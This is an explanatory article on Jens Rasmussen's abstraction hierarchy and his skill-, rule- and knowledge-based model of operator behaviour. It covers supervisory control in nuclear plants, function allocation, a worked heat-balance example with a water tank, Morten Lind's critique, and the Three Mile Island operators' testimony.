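# Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy and the level of purpose left to human supervisors

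## What people do when machines run the process

The abstraction hierarchy is a way of describing a technical system, such as a power station, at five levels, from what the system is for down to what its parts are made of. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) developed it at Risø, Denmark's nuclear research laboratory. He also devised a companion scheme that sorts human performance into practised routine, rule-following, and reasoning from an understanding of the system. Designers of control rooms and other workplaces have used both since the 1980s. Both grew out of the practical problem of determining what people in a highly automated plant are there to do and what they need to know to do it.

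### An operator who rarely touches a valve

In a nuclear power station, automatic controllers normally hold pressures, temperatures and flows at values that somebody chose beforehand. The operator watches, occasionally adjusts one of those values, and seldom opens or closes anything by hand. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) pointed out that people who do almost no manual work cannot rely on a hands-on feel for the process, so they depend on what the displays and controls let them see and do.

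*Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) sketches the usual picture of what happens when something fails in a way no procedure covers. Operators face thousands of instruments, any of which might matter, and hundreds of alarms competing for their attention. The paper borrows an older description of the job as "99% boredom and 1% horror".

In the rare event of a disturbance, according to Rasmussen and Goodstein, the operator first judges what it means for safety and production, and whether to move the plant to a safer state such as standby or emergency shutdown. The operator then considers whether other equipment can take over the lost function, and generally looks for the broken part last. To make the first judgement, the operator must know what the plant is for and which harms it has to avoid.

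Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a US National Research Council workshop in which Rasmussen took part. In their strict definition, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop, which means it measures the process and acts on the measurements without waiting for the person. The name comes from an analogy with a boss who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How far the boss gets involved depends on how intelligent the staff are.

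The supervisor repeats five steps: planning, including setting subgoals; instructing the computer; monitoring it; intervening when necessary; and learning from the result to plan better. The simplest case in the workshop report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. The division of work is less neat in a nuclear plant, where automatic safeguards respond to extreme readings by pushing rods into the reactor to stop the reaction and injecting coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage milder failures entirely by themselves.

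In 1984, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, the prevailing belief was that for most complex processes a human supervisor did far better in non-routine circumstances than any computer built to find the optimal control. Part of the reason was that engineers could not quantify the criteria for good control, or write equations for the system, when conditions were unusual. Without a formula for a good outcome, an optimiser cannot work, and a person has to judge. The workshop also concluded that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Better machines than those of 1984 could make the belief about human skill outdated, but it is less obvious that they would remove the need for a supervisor to set subgoals.

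### Risø and the accidents nobody had planned for

Rasmussen came to these questions through electronics. He joined Risø in 1956 and ran its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen's memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. The department supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments, and equipment in a reactor has to be reliable.

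Engineers of the time treated reliability as a property of equipment. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, gives two reasons why that was not enough. A designer cannot work through every combination of rare faults, and spare equipment against a very rare fault may cost more than anyone will pay. A human operator can improvise a response to faults the design does not cover. But improvising can also cause a disaster, and Rasmussen's group called the human element "the imp of the system". They therefore began to study the operator as one part of the plant, with its own strengths and failure modes.

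The research that followed drew on real work. Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, lists its main sources as experience with a prototype digital console in a research reactor, field studies of professionals repairing electronics and running a conventional power plant, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries.

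*Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969), an early review that shows what motivated the work, covered 29 serious nuclear accidents reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where people handle such material from outside. Most began during experiments, maintenance, first start-up or other non-routine work. Only about five began during settled routine, all of them set off by technical failures. Human actions started roughly three quarters of the 29 accidents, but a simple slip of the hand was essential in only three, presumably because designers had expected slips and guarded against them.

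Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in. About a third of the accidents also involved a departure from a prescribed procedure. He did not attribute this to carelessness, because a procedure that guards against a rare danger is usually a nuisance on a normal day, and people who are good at adapting will skip parts of it.

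Rasmussen reviewed just 29 cases, and he said that he had used subjective judgement to draw only very general points from them. Accident reports also leave out the occasions when an operator noticed something odd and corrected it. The review is therefore better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails. The operators in these cases did not know the condition of the plant, but Rasmussen mostly assumed that they would know what to aim for once they understood what was happening.

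Rasmussen observed that a person facing a strange reading may be trying to explain it, to keep production going, or to protect the plant and its staff. The goal affects which explanations the person takes seriously. His example, taken from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, was the French astronomer Lalande, who found in 1795 that a star had moved between two nights' observations. Lalande crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and so failed to discover Neptune. On Rasmussen's reading, Lalande's goal was to collect and record numbers, not to study a physical system, so he never asked what would follow if the numbers were right. Operators in the accident reports did something similar when they distrusted instruments that pointed to an unlikely but dangerous condition.

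The Risø group recorded electronics technicians thinking aloud as they repaired oscilloscopes, television sets and other instruments, to see how people search for a fault. In the first thirty cases, the technicians made less use of the evidence in front of them than a designer would expect. The picture on a faulty screen often contained nearly enough information to work out the fault by reasoning. The technicians sometimes mentioned the telling feature aloud, but they used it only to choose which subsystem to open. They then ran standard checks, comparing voltages with normal values, and seldom reasoned from how the circuit worked. They kept to these routines even when the experimenters had planted an obvious shortcut.

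Rasmussen called these conclusions premature and noted that a repairer's goal differs from a plant operator's. He still warned that designers, who reason from basic principles in their own work, tend to build displays for people who do the same. The routines were very efficient for most faults but would fail in the rare case where an improbable cause mattered.

Designers could list tasks and procedures only for situations that someone had foreseen, and the worst accidents fell outside those lists. In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems and its Use*, Rasmussen and Lind (1982) wanted to bring some structure to unforeseen situations too, by describing how the plant should work and then looking for departures from that. An operator who knows how much heat should be leaving the reactor, and sees that less is leaving, has located a problem without having to identify the fault.

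A description of this kind starts from the work domain, which is the system that people or machines act on, defined independently of who or what acts on it. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) uses a home as an example. The home's work domain includes the boiler and the warmth it is there to provide, while turning up the thermostat is an activity within the domain. The engineer Kim Vicente held that a model of a work domain should leave activity out, but Naikar and colleagues found that many of the examples by Rasmussen and his co-workers seem to include it. When analysts do leave activity out, the model does not specify whether a person or a computer should do any particular job.

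### Dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which tasks or decisions go to people and which to machines. Research on it began in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, note that researchers have since proposed many other methods but still cite the list. Critics often complain that any such comparison goes out of date as machines improve. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, researchers asked 249 engineering students to judge, for each of the eleven statements, whether people or machines are now better.

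Levels of automation describe how much of a job a machine has taken over. The best-known example is a ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. A person does everything at the lowest step. In the middle of the scale, the computer proposes an action and either waits for approval or goes ahead unless the person objects. At the highest step, it decides and acts alone. The scale doesn't distinguish decisions by what they are about, so choosing a valve setting and choosing the plant's goals could fall on the same step.

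Rasmussen and Lind wrote in 1982 that designers of the kind of plants Rasmussen studied usually automated whatever they could specify well and asked operators to cope with the rest. Operators had information about the system's goals and state and an education in the basics of the process. Rasmussen and Lind thought this clearly inadequate, however hard designers tried to help with detailed instructions. They doubted that any fixed division of tasks would work in complex emergencies, and suggested that operator and computer might consider the same problem in parallel and trade the roles of decision maker and monitor.

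Rasmussen and Goodstein took this further five years later. They treated control of a plant as the joint work of the designer, the automatic system and the operating staff. Since the designer cannot foresee every disturbance, the operator acts as the designer's representative on site and in effect finishes the design for each case. To do that, the operator needs to know the reasons behind the design. For example, an interlock, which blocks an action the designer thought dangerous, may block the one action that might help. Whether to override it depends on why the designer included it. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that such reasons seldom reached the control room. Companies that asked their suppliers often had to search the minutes of old project meetings, because the person who knew had moved to another job.

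Under their proposed remedy, the computer would check the sensors against each other, calculate mass and energy balances, and show where the plant had departed from its intended state. Operators would still set priorities among goals, in light of company policy and the resources at hand. They would supply an understanding of purpose where formulas and procedures were no longer enough. What is left for operators to do when an AI system can also reason about purposes and trade-offs?

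### Competence, authority and the source of the purpose

The question of what is left to human supervisors is hard to answer as it stands, because they might keep any of three different things. Suppose a power station that heats a city loses part of its cooling on a freezing evening. It can keep running at reduced power with a smaller safety margin, or shut down and leave homes cold.

Competence at a level is the ability to reason well about the system in that level's terms. At the level of purpose, this means weighing the cold homes against the risk of an accident and noticing other relevant facts, such as a hospital on the same heating network. Competence at one level does not guarantee competence at another, so an excellent pump engineer may judge this trade-off poorly.

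Authority at a level is the recognised right to make the final decision there. Company rules may give the shift supervisor the final decision on shutting down, even if someone else in the room reasons better, and give a maintenance fitter the final decision on which seal to replace. Rasmussen and Goodstein saw that even the form of a message can shift authority, since a designer who gives an order instead of advice takes the decision away from the operator.

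A system's purpose comes from the people whose ends it is supposed to serve. Here they are the residents, who want warm rooms and no radioactive release. A person can be a source of purpose without having competence or authority. A baby asleep in one of the flats has neither, but is still one of the people the station is there to keep warm. Competence and authority are also separate from each other. A retired engineer who reads about the evening in the newspaper may be fully competent but has no authority, while a supervisor in her first week has authority before she has much competence.

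## The five levels of the abstraction hierarchy

Judging whether a supervisor is competent or has authority at a level requires knowing where that level begins and ends. Rasmussen developed the five levels of the abstraction hierarchy in papers published between 1979 and 1986, basing them partly on how people think at work. In 1981, Rasmussen and Lind noted that the levels are closely related to the descriptions of plants they had found in recordings of people thinking aloud.

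A small water-heating system can illustrate all five levels. Suppose a tank supplies a laundry with 5 kilograms of water per second at 40 °C. A pump pushes feedwater at 10 °C into the tank, and five identical electric elements heat it.

### From the laundry's needs to the wiring

At the top level, functional purpose, an analyst describes what the system is for and which limits it must respect, in terms of the world outside it. The laundry needs a steady supply of warm water at an affordable price, and the water must not be hot enough to scald anyone. Larger systems usually have several purposes. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) describes a power station that has to meet its customers' demand at a competitive price, within rules on safety and pollution. Its owners also want a return on their investment, which may lead them to heat homes or greenhouses,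 or breed salmon, with energy that would otherwise be wasted.

Abstract function comes next. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, summarises Rasmussen's 1986 definition as a general network of causes, expressed as flows of energy, mass, information or money. In the tank, as much water must leave as enters, and the heat going in must match the heat the water carries away. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.18 kilojoules, so if the tank loses almost no heat through its walls, it needs

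5 × 4.18 × (40 − 10) = 627 kilowatts.

The answer is the same whether the heat comes from electricity, gas or a hot spring.

At the third level, generalized function, the analyst names the standard jobs the system does, such as pumping, storing, heating and controlling temperature, without naming the equipment. The analyst defines each job only by its inputs and outputs, so any device that moves enough water at enough pressure counts as a pump.

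Physical function, the fourth level, covers what particular components do and can do. Each of the tank's heating elements can turn about 125 kilowatts of electricity into heat. A centrifugal pump flings water outwards with a spinning wheel, while a piston pump pushes it out of a cylinder. The two may do the same job in a plant, but Rasmussen and colleagues point out that an operator has to control them differently. Charts that relate a pump's pressure, flow and rotation speed belong at this level.

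Physical form, the lowest level, covers the appearance, material and location of the parts. An electrician needs this information to find the third element behind the second access panel. Rasmussen and colleagues observed that people seldom search by form alone. Someone who wants a drink looks for anything that will hold water, whatever its shape, unless they want a particular jug.

Each step up the hierarchy drops some physical detail but also adds the principle by which the parts below work together. In a man-made system, that principle comes from the purpose. For example, a complete list of the tank's pipes, wires and bolts would not include the fact that the laundry needs water at 40 °C. Rasmussen and Lind therefore rejected the view that the higher levels are just the lower ones with the detail left out.

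Amelink's analysis of landing an aircraft shows what a pilot can gain from a middle level. The pilot wants to reach a target speed and a target height, and has a throttle and an elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. Neither control governs one target by itself. Amelink connected the controls to the targets through the aircraft's total energy,

E = ½mV² + mgh,

where m is the aircraft's mass, V its speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The throttle changes how fast the aircraft gains or loses total energy. The elevator trades height for speed, or speed for height, and hardly affects the total. A pilot who is too high and too slow by matching amounts of energy can therefore correct both with the elevator, but a pilot who is too low and too slow needs the engine. Height and speed readings contain all the information for this conclusion,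 but the pilot has to know about energy to draw it.

Rasmussen and colleagues described the levels as human conventions for representing a single physical world, chosen because they help people make decisions.

### Reasons run downward and causes run upward

A means-ends relation links each level to the next. According to Rasmussen and Goodstein, an operator dealing with a function at one level can learn why the plant needs it from the level above, and how the plant achieves it from the level below. The tank heats water because the water must take up 627 kilowatts, and it does so with five electric elements. When the operator's attention shifts to the elements, heating becomes the reason they are there, and their metal and wiring explain how they work.

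Most of these links branch. The laundry could heat its water with gas instead, and the electric elements could also keep the tank from freezing when the laundry is shut. Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of a plant that has run out of cooling pumps and uses a fire hydrant to keep its water circulating. An operator finds that option by asking what else could circulate water rather than looking for another pump of the same model. Each choice also has side effects at the levels above. Pumps differ in noise, power consumption and upkeep, and a pump in use in one place is not available in another.

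Rasmussen and colleagues wrote that people have to make decisions only because of the many-to-many mapping between purposes and equipment. If each purpose could be achieved in only one way and each device had only one use, there would be nothing to decide. This shows that someone or something has to choose, but not that the chooser has to be human.

Reasons for proper function run downward through the levels. The laundry needs water at 40 °C, so the water must take up 627 kilowatts, so the tank must heat it, so the designer chose five elements of about 125 kilowatts each and cables thick enough to supply them. Causes of failure run upward. The laundry's needs can't explain why a terminal corrodes, but the corrosion disables an element, which weakens the heating, so the heat balance falls short and the laundry gets lukewarm water.

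Physics alone cannot identify a fault either. Water obeys the same laws in a broken tank as in a sound one, and 34 °C might be ideal for a paddling pool. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that a state is a fault only in relation to what people intended. Rasmussen and Lind described the operator's task as starting from a gap between the proper function, worked out from above, and the actual function, worked out from below. A change in either function can create this gap. If the laundry starts asking for 45 °C, the tank needs about 732 kilowatts and is about 105 kilowatts short, even though nothing has broken.

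Rasmussen and Goodstein found that manuals explain well how components combine into larger functions, because standard engineering analysis works in that direction, but that the reasons behind a design seldom reach the operators. This may do little harm in a system of moderate size, where staff see the effects of most parts often enough to work out what they are for. But a large and dangerous plant also contains equipment for events that may never happen, and staff learn nothing about that equipment from daily experience.

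In *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how she applied the hierarchy to engineering specifications, especially to statements of requirements. Her intent specifications arrange a system's documents by level, so that an engineer who doubts a requirement can look one level up for the reason for it.

The direction of reasons also helps to explain why an operator in a disturbance judges the consequences for production and safety first and looks for the root cause last. The operator is working down from functional purpose to individual components. According to Rasmussen and Lind, it helps to start at the top because the most urgent decisions are usually there, and because working down narrows the operator's attention from the whole plant to the part where things have gone wrong, which leaves less to search.

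This is a rule of thumb. Rasmussen and Goodstein themselves set aside how knowing the physical cause may help an operator understand the situation, and in practice it can help a great deal. An operator who suspects a stuck valve may be unable to judge whether the plant is safe until somebody checks it. The choice of level is also circular, as Rasmussen and Lind (1982) acknowledged in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*. The right level for describing a disturbance depends on the operator's goal, and the goal depends on what has happened to the plant. Operators therefore need some way of moving between levels before they have settled on one.

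Starting a plant goes in the opposite direction. Operators must get separate units running at one level before joining them into a function at the next level up.

### A tank that runs cold

One morning the temperature at the tank's outlet falls and settles at 34 °C. The flow meter still reads 5 kilograms per second and the feedwater thermometer still reads 10 °C.

At the level of functional purpose, the operator can see that the laundry is getting the right amount of water, but the water is six degrees too cool. Nobody is in danger of scalding, so the tank can keep running while the operator investigates. The operator cannot yet tell whether anything is broken.

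A heat balance, at the level of abstract function, gives the problem a size. The water is taking up

5 × 4.18 × (34 − 10) ≈ 502 kilowatts,

so about 125 of the intended 627 kilowatts are missing, or one fifth. Because the temperature has settled, the tank is no longer drawing on heat stored in its water, and the operator can rule that out as a complication. The missing amount happens to equal the output of one element. This is a strong hint, but the balance cannot show where the heat has gone.

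The hint could even be false, because the operator has to calculate the energy balance from instrument readings. Rasmussen and Lind stressed that a flow meter measures a flow of liquid directly, whereas someone has to compute a flow of energy. If the flow meter has stuck and the true flow is 6.25 kilograms per second, the heater is delivering its full 627 kilowatts, but to more water than intended. If the feedwater thermometer is wrong and the true temperature is 4 °C, the heater is also working properly. Either situation would produce water at 34 °C, as would a faulty heater.

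The balance is especially useful early on. Suppose the tank holds 3,000 kilograms of well-mixed water when one element dies. The rate at which the stored water gains heat equals the heat supplied minus the heat carried away:

3,000 × 4.18 × dT/dt = 502 − 5 × 4.18 × (T − 10),

where T is the temperature in the tank and t the time in seconds. Starting from 40 °C, the solution is approximately T = 34 + 6e^(−t/600). After one minute the outlet is still at 39.4 °C, and after ten minutes it is at 36.2 °C. An operator who watches only the temperature may notice nothing for some time. An operator who can compare the heater's power with the required 627 kilowatts sees the whole shortfall at once. Displays built on the hierarchy make comparisons of this kind visible.

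At the level of generalized function, the operator asks which function is going badly. If the electricity meter shows that the heater is drawing 627 kilowatts, heating is working, and either heat is escaping or a reading is wrong. If the heater is drawing only 502 kilowatts, either heating has weakened or the temperature control is setting the power too low. The operator can also look for a substitute heat source at this level, such as steam from the laundry's boiler, without knowing which part has failed.

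Tests on the individual elements, at the level of physical function, show that four are drawing about 125 kilowatts each and one is drawing nothing. An electrician who knew only this could not say whether the failure mattered. In summer, when the feedwater arrives at 16 °C, the tank needs only 502 kilowatts to reach 40 °C, so the same dead element does not affect the laundry.

The electrician completes the diagnosis at the level of physical form, finding that the terminal on the third element has corroded and that the tank must be drained to reach it. Looking at the parts was a poor way to begin, since a dead element can look exactly like a working one. But the terminal's position now matters at every level up to the top, because the repair will interrupt the laundry's supply.

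Until then, the operator can use the 502 kilowatts to supply 5 kilograms of water per second at 34 °C, or 4 kilograms per second at the proper 40 °C. Both options satisfy the heat balance, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the laundry's staff would prefer cooler water or less of it.

### A level is not a post

The hierarchy describes the work domain, and the description of the tank so far does not place anyone at a particular level. The same electrician may think about a corroded terminal and, a minute later, about the laundry's opening hours. This is easy to forget because the hierarchy resembles several other schemes that arrange things in levels.

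A plant can also be divided into parts, from subsystems to the equipment within them and so on down to nuts and bolts. Rasmussen and Lind treated this as a separate dimension from abstraction, since it changes how finely a person looks at the system but not the kind of description. A photograph of the complete tank shows the whole at the level of physical form. The heat that one element adds to the water is a fact about a part at the level of abstract function. In practice the two dimensions tend to go together. Naikar and colleagues report that in Rasmussen's studies, people thought about purposes for the plant as a whole and about physical form for single components.

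The abstraction hierarchy also differs from a list of tasks. Naikar and colleagues illustrate this with a home. An analyst who watches the residents may record that they come in through the front door, but miss the day they forget their keys and climb through a window. Mapping the house instead would record its doors, windows and chimney, including ways in that nobody has used yet. For the same reason, a furnace and a fireplace belong in the hierarchy as means of keeping warm, but going down to the basement to light the furnace does not, because it is an action.

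Rasmussen and Lind classed the hierarchy as a layered description of one system and distinguished it from hierarchies of goals and of decision-making. They considered the difference between goals and decision-making essential when dividing control between an operator and a computer. Rasmussen's chapter *A cognitive engineering approach to the modelling of decision making* (1986) likewise treats the problem domain, the decision task and the organisation of the decision-makers as separate dimensions. The hierarchy is therefore not a chain of command. A company can have managers settle purposes and fitters choose which seal to use, but that is a decision about authority, which the company could have made differently.

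Levels of automation, such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps, can combine with any level of the hierarchy. A computer could propose supplying 4 kilograms of water instead of 5 and wait for approval, while a person replaces a fuse without a machine's help, and the reverse is also possible.

People can still appear in the hierarchy as part of the system. Rasmussen and colleagues counted staff among a hospital's resources, alongside its buildings and equipment. Amelink at first excluded the operator and any automation the designer had yet to create from the work domain, but included existing automation. The designer of a car's cruise control, for example, would treat the computer that already runs the engine as part of the car. Leaving people out did not work when Amelink analysed sailboat racing, because a skipper's tactics depend on how well the crew can handle the boat. The crew's performance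 is therefore one of the skipper's means. For supervision, this means that a person can be a resource in one description of the work and the decision-maker in another.

### The two senses of abstract function

In the papers of the early 1980s, abstract function meant the structure of causes and the flows of mass, energy and information. By 1990, Rasmussen and colleagues had listed "priority measures" first at this level and added flows of people and money. The change came as the Risø group moved from process plants to hospitals, libraries and factories, where heat is seldom a main concern.

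They kept one level because, they argued, people need common terms to coordinate very different functions. In a power station, energy provides such terms. A hospital can compare surgery, nursing, research and catering by their use of money and staff or by their effect on patients. Rasmussen and colleagues noted that mass and energy are conserved by laws of nature, whereas money and the number of people are conserved by human conventions against burning money or killing people. In their hospital example, this level includes the probability of a cure, the speed of a treatment weighed against its side effects, the patient's suffering, the cost and the value for research.

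Naikar and colleagues completed the shift in 2005 by naming the level "values and priority measures", which they defined as the criteria a system uses to measure its progress towards its purposes. They also renamed the three levels from generalized function down, but changed their content less.

Engineers can settle a disagreement about a balance by measuring, but measurements may not settle a disagreement about priorities. If the tank's heat balance does not add up, somebody has misread an instrument or heat is going somewhere unexpected, and better measurements will eventually show which. Two doctors who disagree about whether a faster cure is worth worse side effects may agree on every measurement and still differ, because the answer depends on what the patient cares about. Money involves both kinds of reasoning. An accountant can prove that the hospital's books balance, but not that the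 new scanner was a better purchase than ten more nurses.

The tank needs both kinds of reasoning. With four working elements, the flow in kilograms per second multiplied by the rise in temperature must equal 120, so the operator could choose 5 × 24, 4 × 30 or any combination in between. The operator uses the balance to work out these options and the laundry's priorities to rank them. Someone could be excellent at working out the options but have no idea how to rank them. A claim that a person or a computer is competent at the level of abstract function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these skills they have.

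The dominant sense depends on the system. In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, Rasmussen (1985) distinguished causal systems from intentional ones. Naikar and colleagues explain that people can predict a causal system, such as a process plant, mainly from the laws of nature, and an intentional one, such as a university, mainly from its rules, conventions and values. The same home can be mostly causal for an analyst studying how it keeps out the rain and mostly intentional for one studying the wellbeing of the family inside.

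### Lind's criticism

Morten Lind, Rasmussen's co-author in the early 1980s, published a detailed critique of the hierarchy, *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003). He argued that the levels and the links between them were too vaguely defined. He wanted analysts to give up a fixed number of levels and pay more attention to identifying the right ones for each system. He also warned that making the hierarchy more precise would reduce the range of work it could describe.

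Lind could compare the hierarchy with multilevel flow models, which he and Rasmussen had already presented in 1982. These represent a plant with a small set of standard symbols for what happens to mass and energy, including storage, transport, distribution and barriers. The tank would appear as storage, the pump as transport and the insulation as a barrier to heat. The modeller uses the same symbols for the whole plant and for its subsystems, and connects the flows to goals, such as the safety of a nuclear station. Because the symbols have fixed meanings, a computer can reason with them. It compares measured flows with intended ones and traces where they diverge. It does not need a catalogue of known faults, which is a considerable advantage when a disturbance is unforeseen.

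Amelink goes through Lind's objections to the hierarchy. One is that it cannot distinguish between two senses of "function". A coin functions as money because people agree that it does, while a pump can move water because of how it is built. Another is that the hierarchy places every means below its end, so it cannot represent the circular dependencies in real systems. If a pump is cooled by the water it moves, the pump and the flow are each a means of maintaining the other. Lind also found that mass and energy balances are not enough to express the overall purpose of a power plant, and that analysts get little guidance on where to find the necessary knowledge or on which level to put it.

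In reply to the complaint about the number of levels, Amelink says that Rasmussen prescribed neither the number nor the exact labels, and that the five levels are a starting point that has worked well. Naikar and colleagues also allow the number to vary, and other authors have added a sixth level. Lind criticizes the grid that many analysts draw, with levels of abstraction down the side and parts and wholes along the top. The corners of this grid are often empty. Amelink attributes this problem to popular examples rather than to Rasmussen's definition, because Rasmussen broke each level into parts separately.

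Naikar and colleagues responded to the criticism of method with a nine-step procedure that runs from defining the purpose of the analysis to validating the result. A procedure makes it more likely that two analysts will work in the same way, but it does less to ensure that they mean the same thing by a level. Amelink largely concedes Lind's point here, naming uncertainty about what exactly the hierarchy represents as one of the main obstacles to using it.

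Control systems cause the most persistent trouble. The tank's thermostat switches the elements on and off to hold the water at 40 °C. It is a piece of equipment, which suggests a low level, but it works by comparing the actual temperature with the one the laundry needs, which seems to belong much higher up. Lind held that an adequate model needs two closely connected hierarchies, one for the process and one for its control. Lind's *Means and ends of control* argues that the difficulty affects means-ends analysis in general, not just Rasmussen's version. Amelink gave each control problem its own hierarchy and nested them. For a small unmanned aircraft this produced six, from the physics of flight at the bottom, through steering and navigation, to missions that several aircraft carry out together. This solution keeps the five levels but gives up a single top, since the purpose of the navigation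 system, for instance, is only a means to the mission.

Lind's warning about range seems right. Flow models are precise because they describe mass and energy, but they cannot represent a patient's suffering. The vaguer hierarchy can include both physical equipment and suffering, but the boundaries between its levels are then partly up to the analyst. One analyst could treat the choice between less water at 40 °C and more at 34 °C as a question about what the tank is for. Another could treat it as a question of priorities among purposes that the laundry has already settled. If the laundry's rule is that people decide purposes and the computer handles everything below, the first analyst has given the decision to the operator and the second to the computer.

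## Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour

The five levels describe a system, but not how people operate it. An operator can turn down a heater out of habit, by following an instruction, or by working out from scratch how much heat the water needs. In 1983 Rasmussen called these skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. He wanted designers to be able to predict which of them a display would prompt, especially in rare emergencies.

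### Habit, rule and reasoning

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control once a person has decided to act. Examples include handwriting, cycling and playing an instrument. These movements are mostly too fast for people to correct each error as it happens, so people follow a practised pattern and use their senses to keep it lined up with their surroundings. Rasmussen cited an experiment by the psychologist Richard Pew in which people tracked a target that moved back and forth. They corrected their errors while the target moved slowly, but switched to reproducing its pattern once the target completed a cycle every one to two seconds. A cyclist can decide to take more care on a slippery road, but usually can't explain how they keep their balance.

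In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a manual, or a problem the person once solved. People can normally state the rules they use, but they often don't state the goal, because recognising the situation is enough to trigger the rule. Rasmussen compared the selection of rules to the survival of the fittest, since people keep the rules that have worked. A rule therefore reflects how the environment behaved in the past, and it may fail without warning when the environment changes.

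Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits the situation. The name is slightly misleading, since a rule is also a kind of knowledge. The person states the goal explicitly, thinks of several plans and tests them against the goal, by trying them out or by using a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. Reasoning from a model is slow because people can keep only a few elements in mind at once. Rasmussen also found that they tend to continue one line of thought instead of going back to develop another.

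The modes usually work together. In an example from Rasmussen and Lind, a single decision to go home for dinner may be enough to get a driver there if nothing disturbs the journey. If the road is closed, the driver follows a rule about diversion signs, and if the diversion is flooded, the driver has to think. The boundary between skill and rule is blurred and depends on training and attention, so a learner driver changes gear by rule and an experienced driver by skill.

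The psychologist James Reason later based a classification of human error on the three modes. *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a software practitioner's post on Surfing Complexity, summarises this classification. Slips and lapses happen in the skill-based mode, as when an operator accidentally turns the knob next to the intended one. A rule-based mistake could involve applying a sound rule in the wrong situation, and a knowledge-based mistake could come from misunderstanding how the plant works.

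### One flowmeter, read in three ways

Each mode uses a different kind of information. Rasmussen called these signals, signs and symbols, and illustrated them with a single flowmeter beside a valve.

An operator holding the flow at a set point by hand watches the gauge needle and keeps adjusting the valve to close the gap between the needle and the mark. The needle's position is then a signal, a continuous quantity that guides movement and has no further meaning.

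On a routine check, the operator treats the same needle as a sign, which triggers a familiar action. When the valve is open, the needle should be at the set point, and if it is not, the operator adjusts the flow. When the valve is closed, the needle should be at zero, and if it is not, the operator recalibrates the meter.

Suppose the operator recalibrates the meter and it still shows a flow through the closed valve. The operator has no rule left to apply, so he or she has to consider what the meter measures and how it is connected to the valve and the pipe, and may suspect a leak. The needle is now a symbol, a piece of information that stands for something in a model of the system and that a person can use in reasoning. People can use signs to choose which rule to apply, but not to make new rules or to predict how the plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

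The same dial can be read as a signal, a sign or a symbol. Rasmussen held that the kind of information generally depends on the intentions and expectations of the person reading it, not on how the designer presents it. Surfing Complexity gives the height of mercury in a thermometer as an example of a signal, a red traffic light as a sign and a software error log as a symbol. But a parent who keeps a child at home whenever the thermometer passes 38 °C is using it as a sign, and a doctor who wonders why a fever has returned is using it as a symbol.

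### The procedure that nobody had written

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. But the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

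Rasmussen quoted two of the operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, from their testimony to Congress. Frederick had seen the high level and attributed it to too much water. He explained that he had used the emergency procedure to interpret the gauge, and that the procedure covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. In other accidents, operators could draw the wrong conclusions from the readings. Hardly any instrument showed directly what was happening in the system, he said, "They are all implied measurements."

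Faust told the hearing that the crew were considering several procedures because no single one covered what was happening. The one they needed "has not been written, in fact", he said, and "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by."

In Rasmussen's terms, Frederick had read the level as a sign. To read it as a symbol, he would have had to ask what else could raise the level while the reactor was losing water. Rasmussen used the testimony to show how hard it is to switch from signs to symbols and to stop looking for a rule that does not exist. The two men were speaking after investigators had worked out the cause, and they had reason to stress the limits of their procedures. Their account is a vivid example of the difficulty, but it isn't evidence of how common it is.

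After the accident, many in the nuclear industry advocated procedures based on symptoms. These let operators start from the readings, whereas the older procedures required them to decide which accident they were facing, such as a small loss of coolant, before they could find the right instructions. Rasmussen and Goodstein compared the symptom-based procedures to a naturalist's field guide, because they lead the operator through the diagnosis purely by rules. They would have helped with part of Faust's problem, since the crew would not have had to name the accident first. But somebody still has to foresee the patterns of symptoms. Rasmussen and Goodstein warned that such aids could give trivial answers in common situations and wrong ones in rare situations, and that operators would then stop trusting them.

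### Up and down the decision ladder

Rasmussen drew a second diagram, the decision ladder, to show the steps between noticing that something is wrong and acting on it. According to Rasmussen and Lind, it came from recordings of plant operators thinking aloud. The recordings revealed little about how the operators thought, but the operators kept stating what they had just established, such as the plant's condition. Rasmussen could arrange these statements in a logical order, and the steps between them became the rungs of the ladder.

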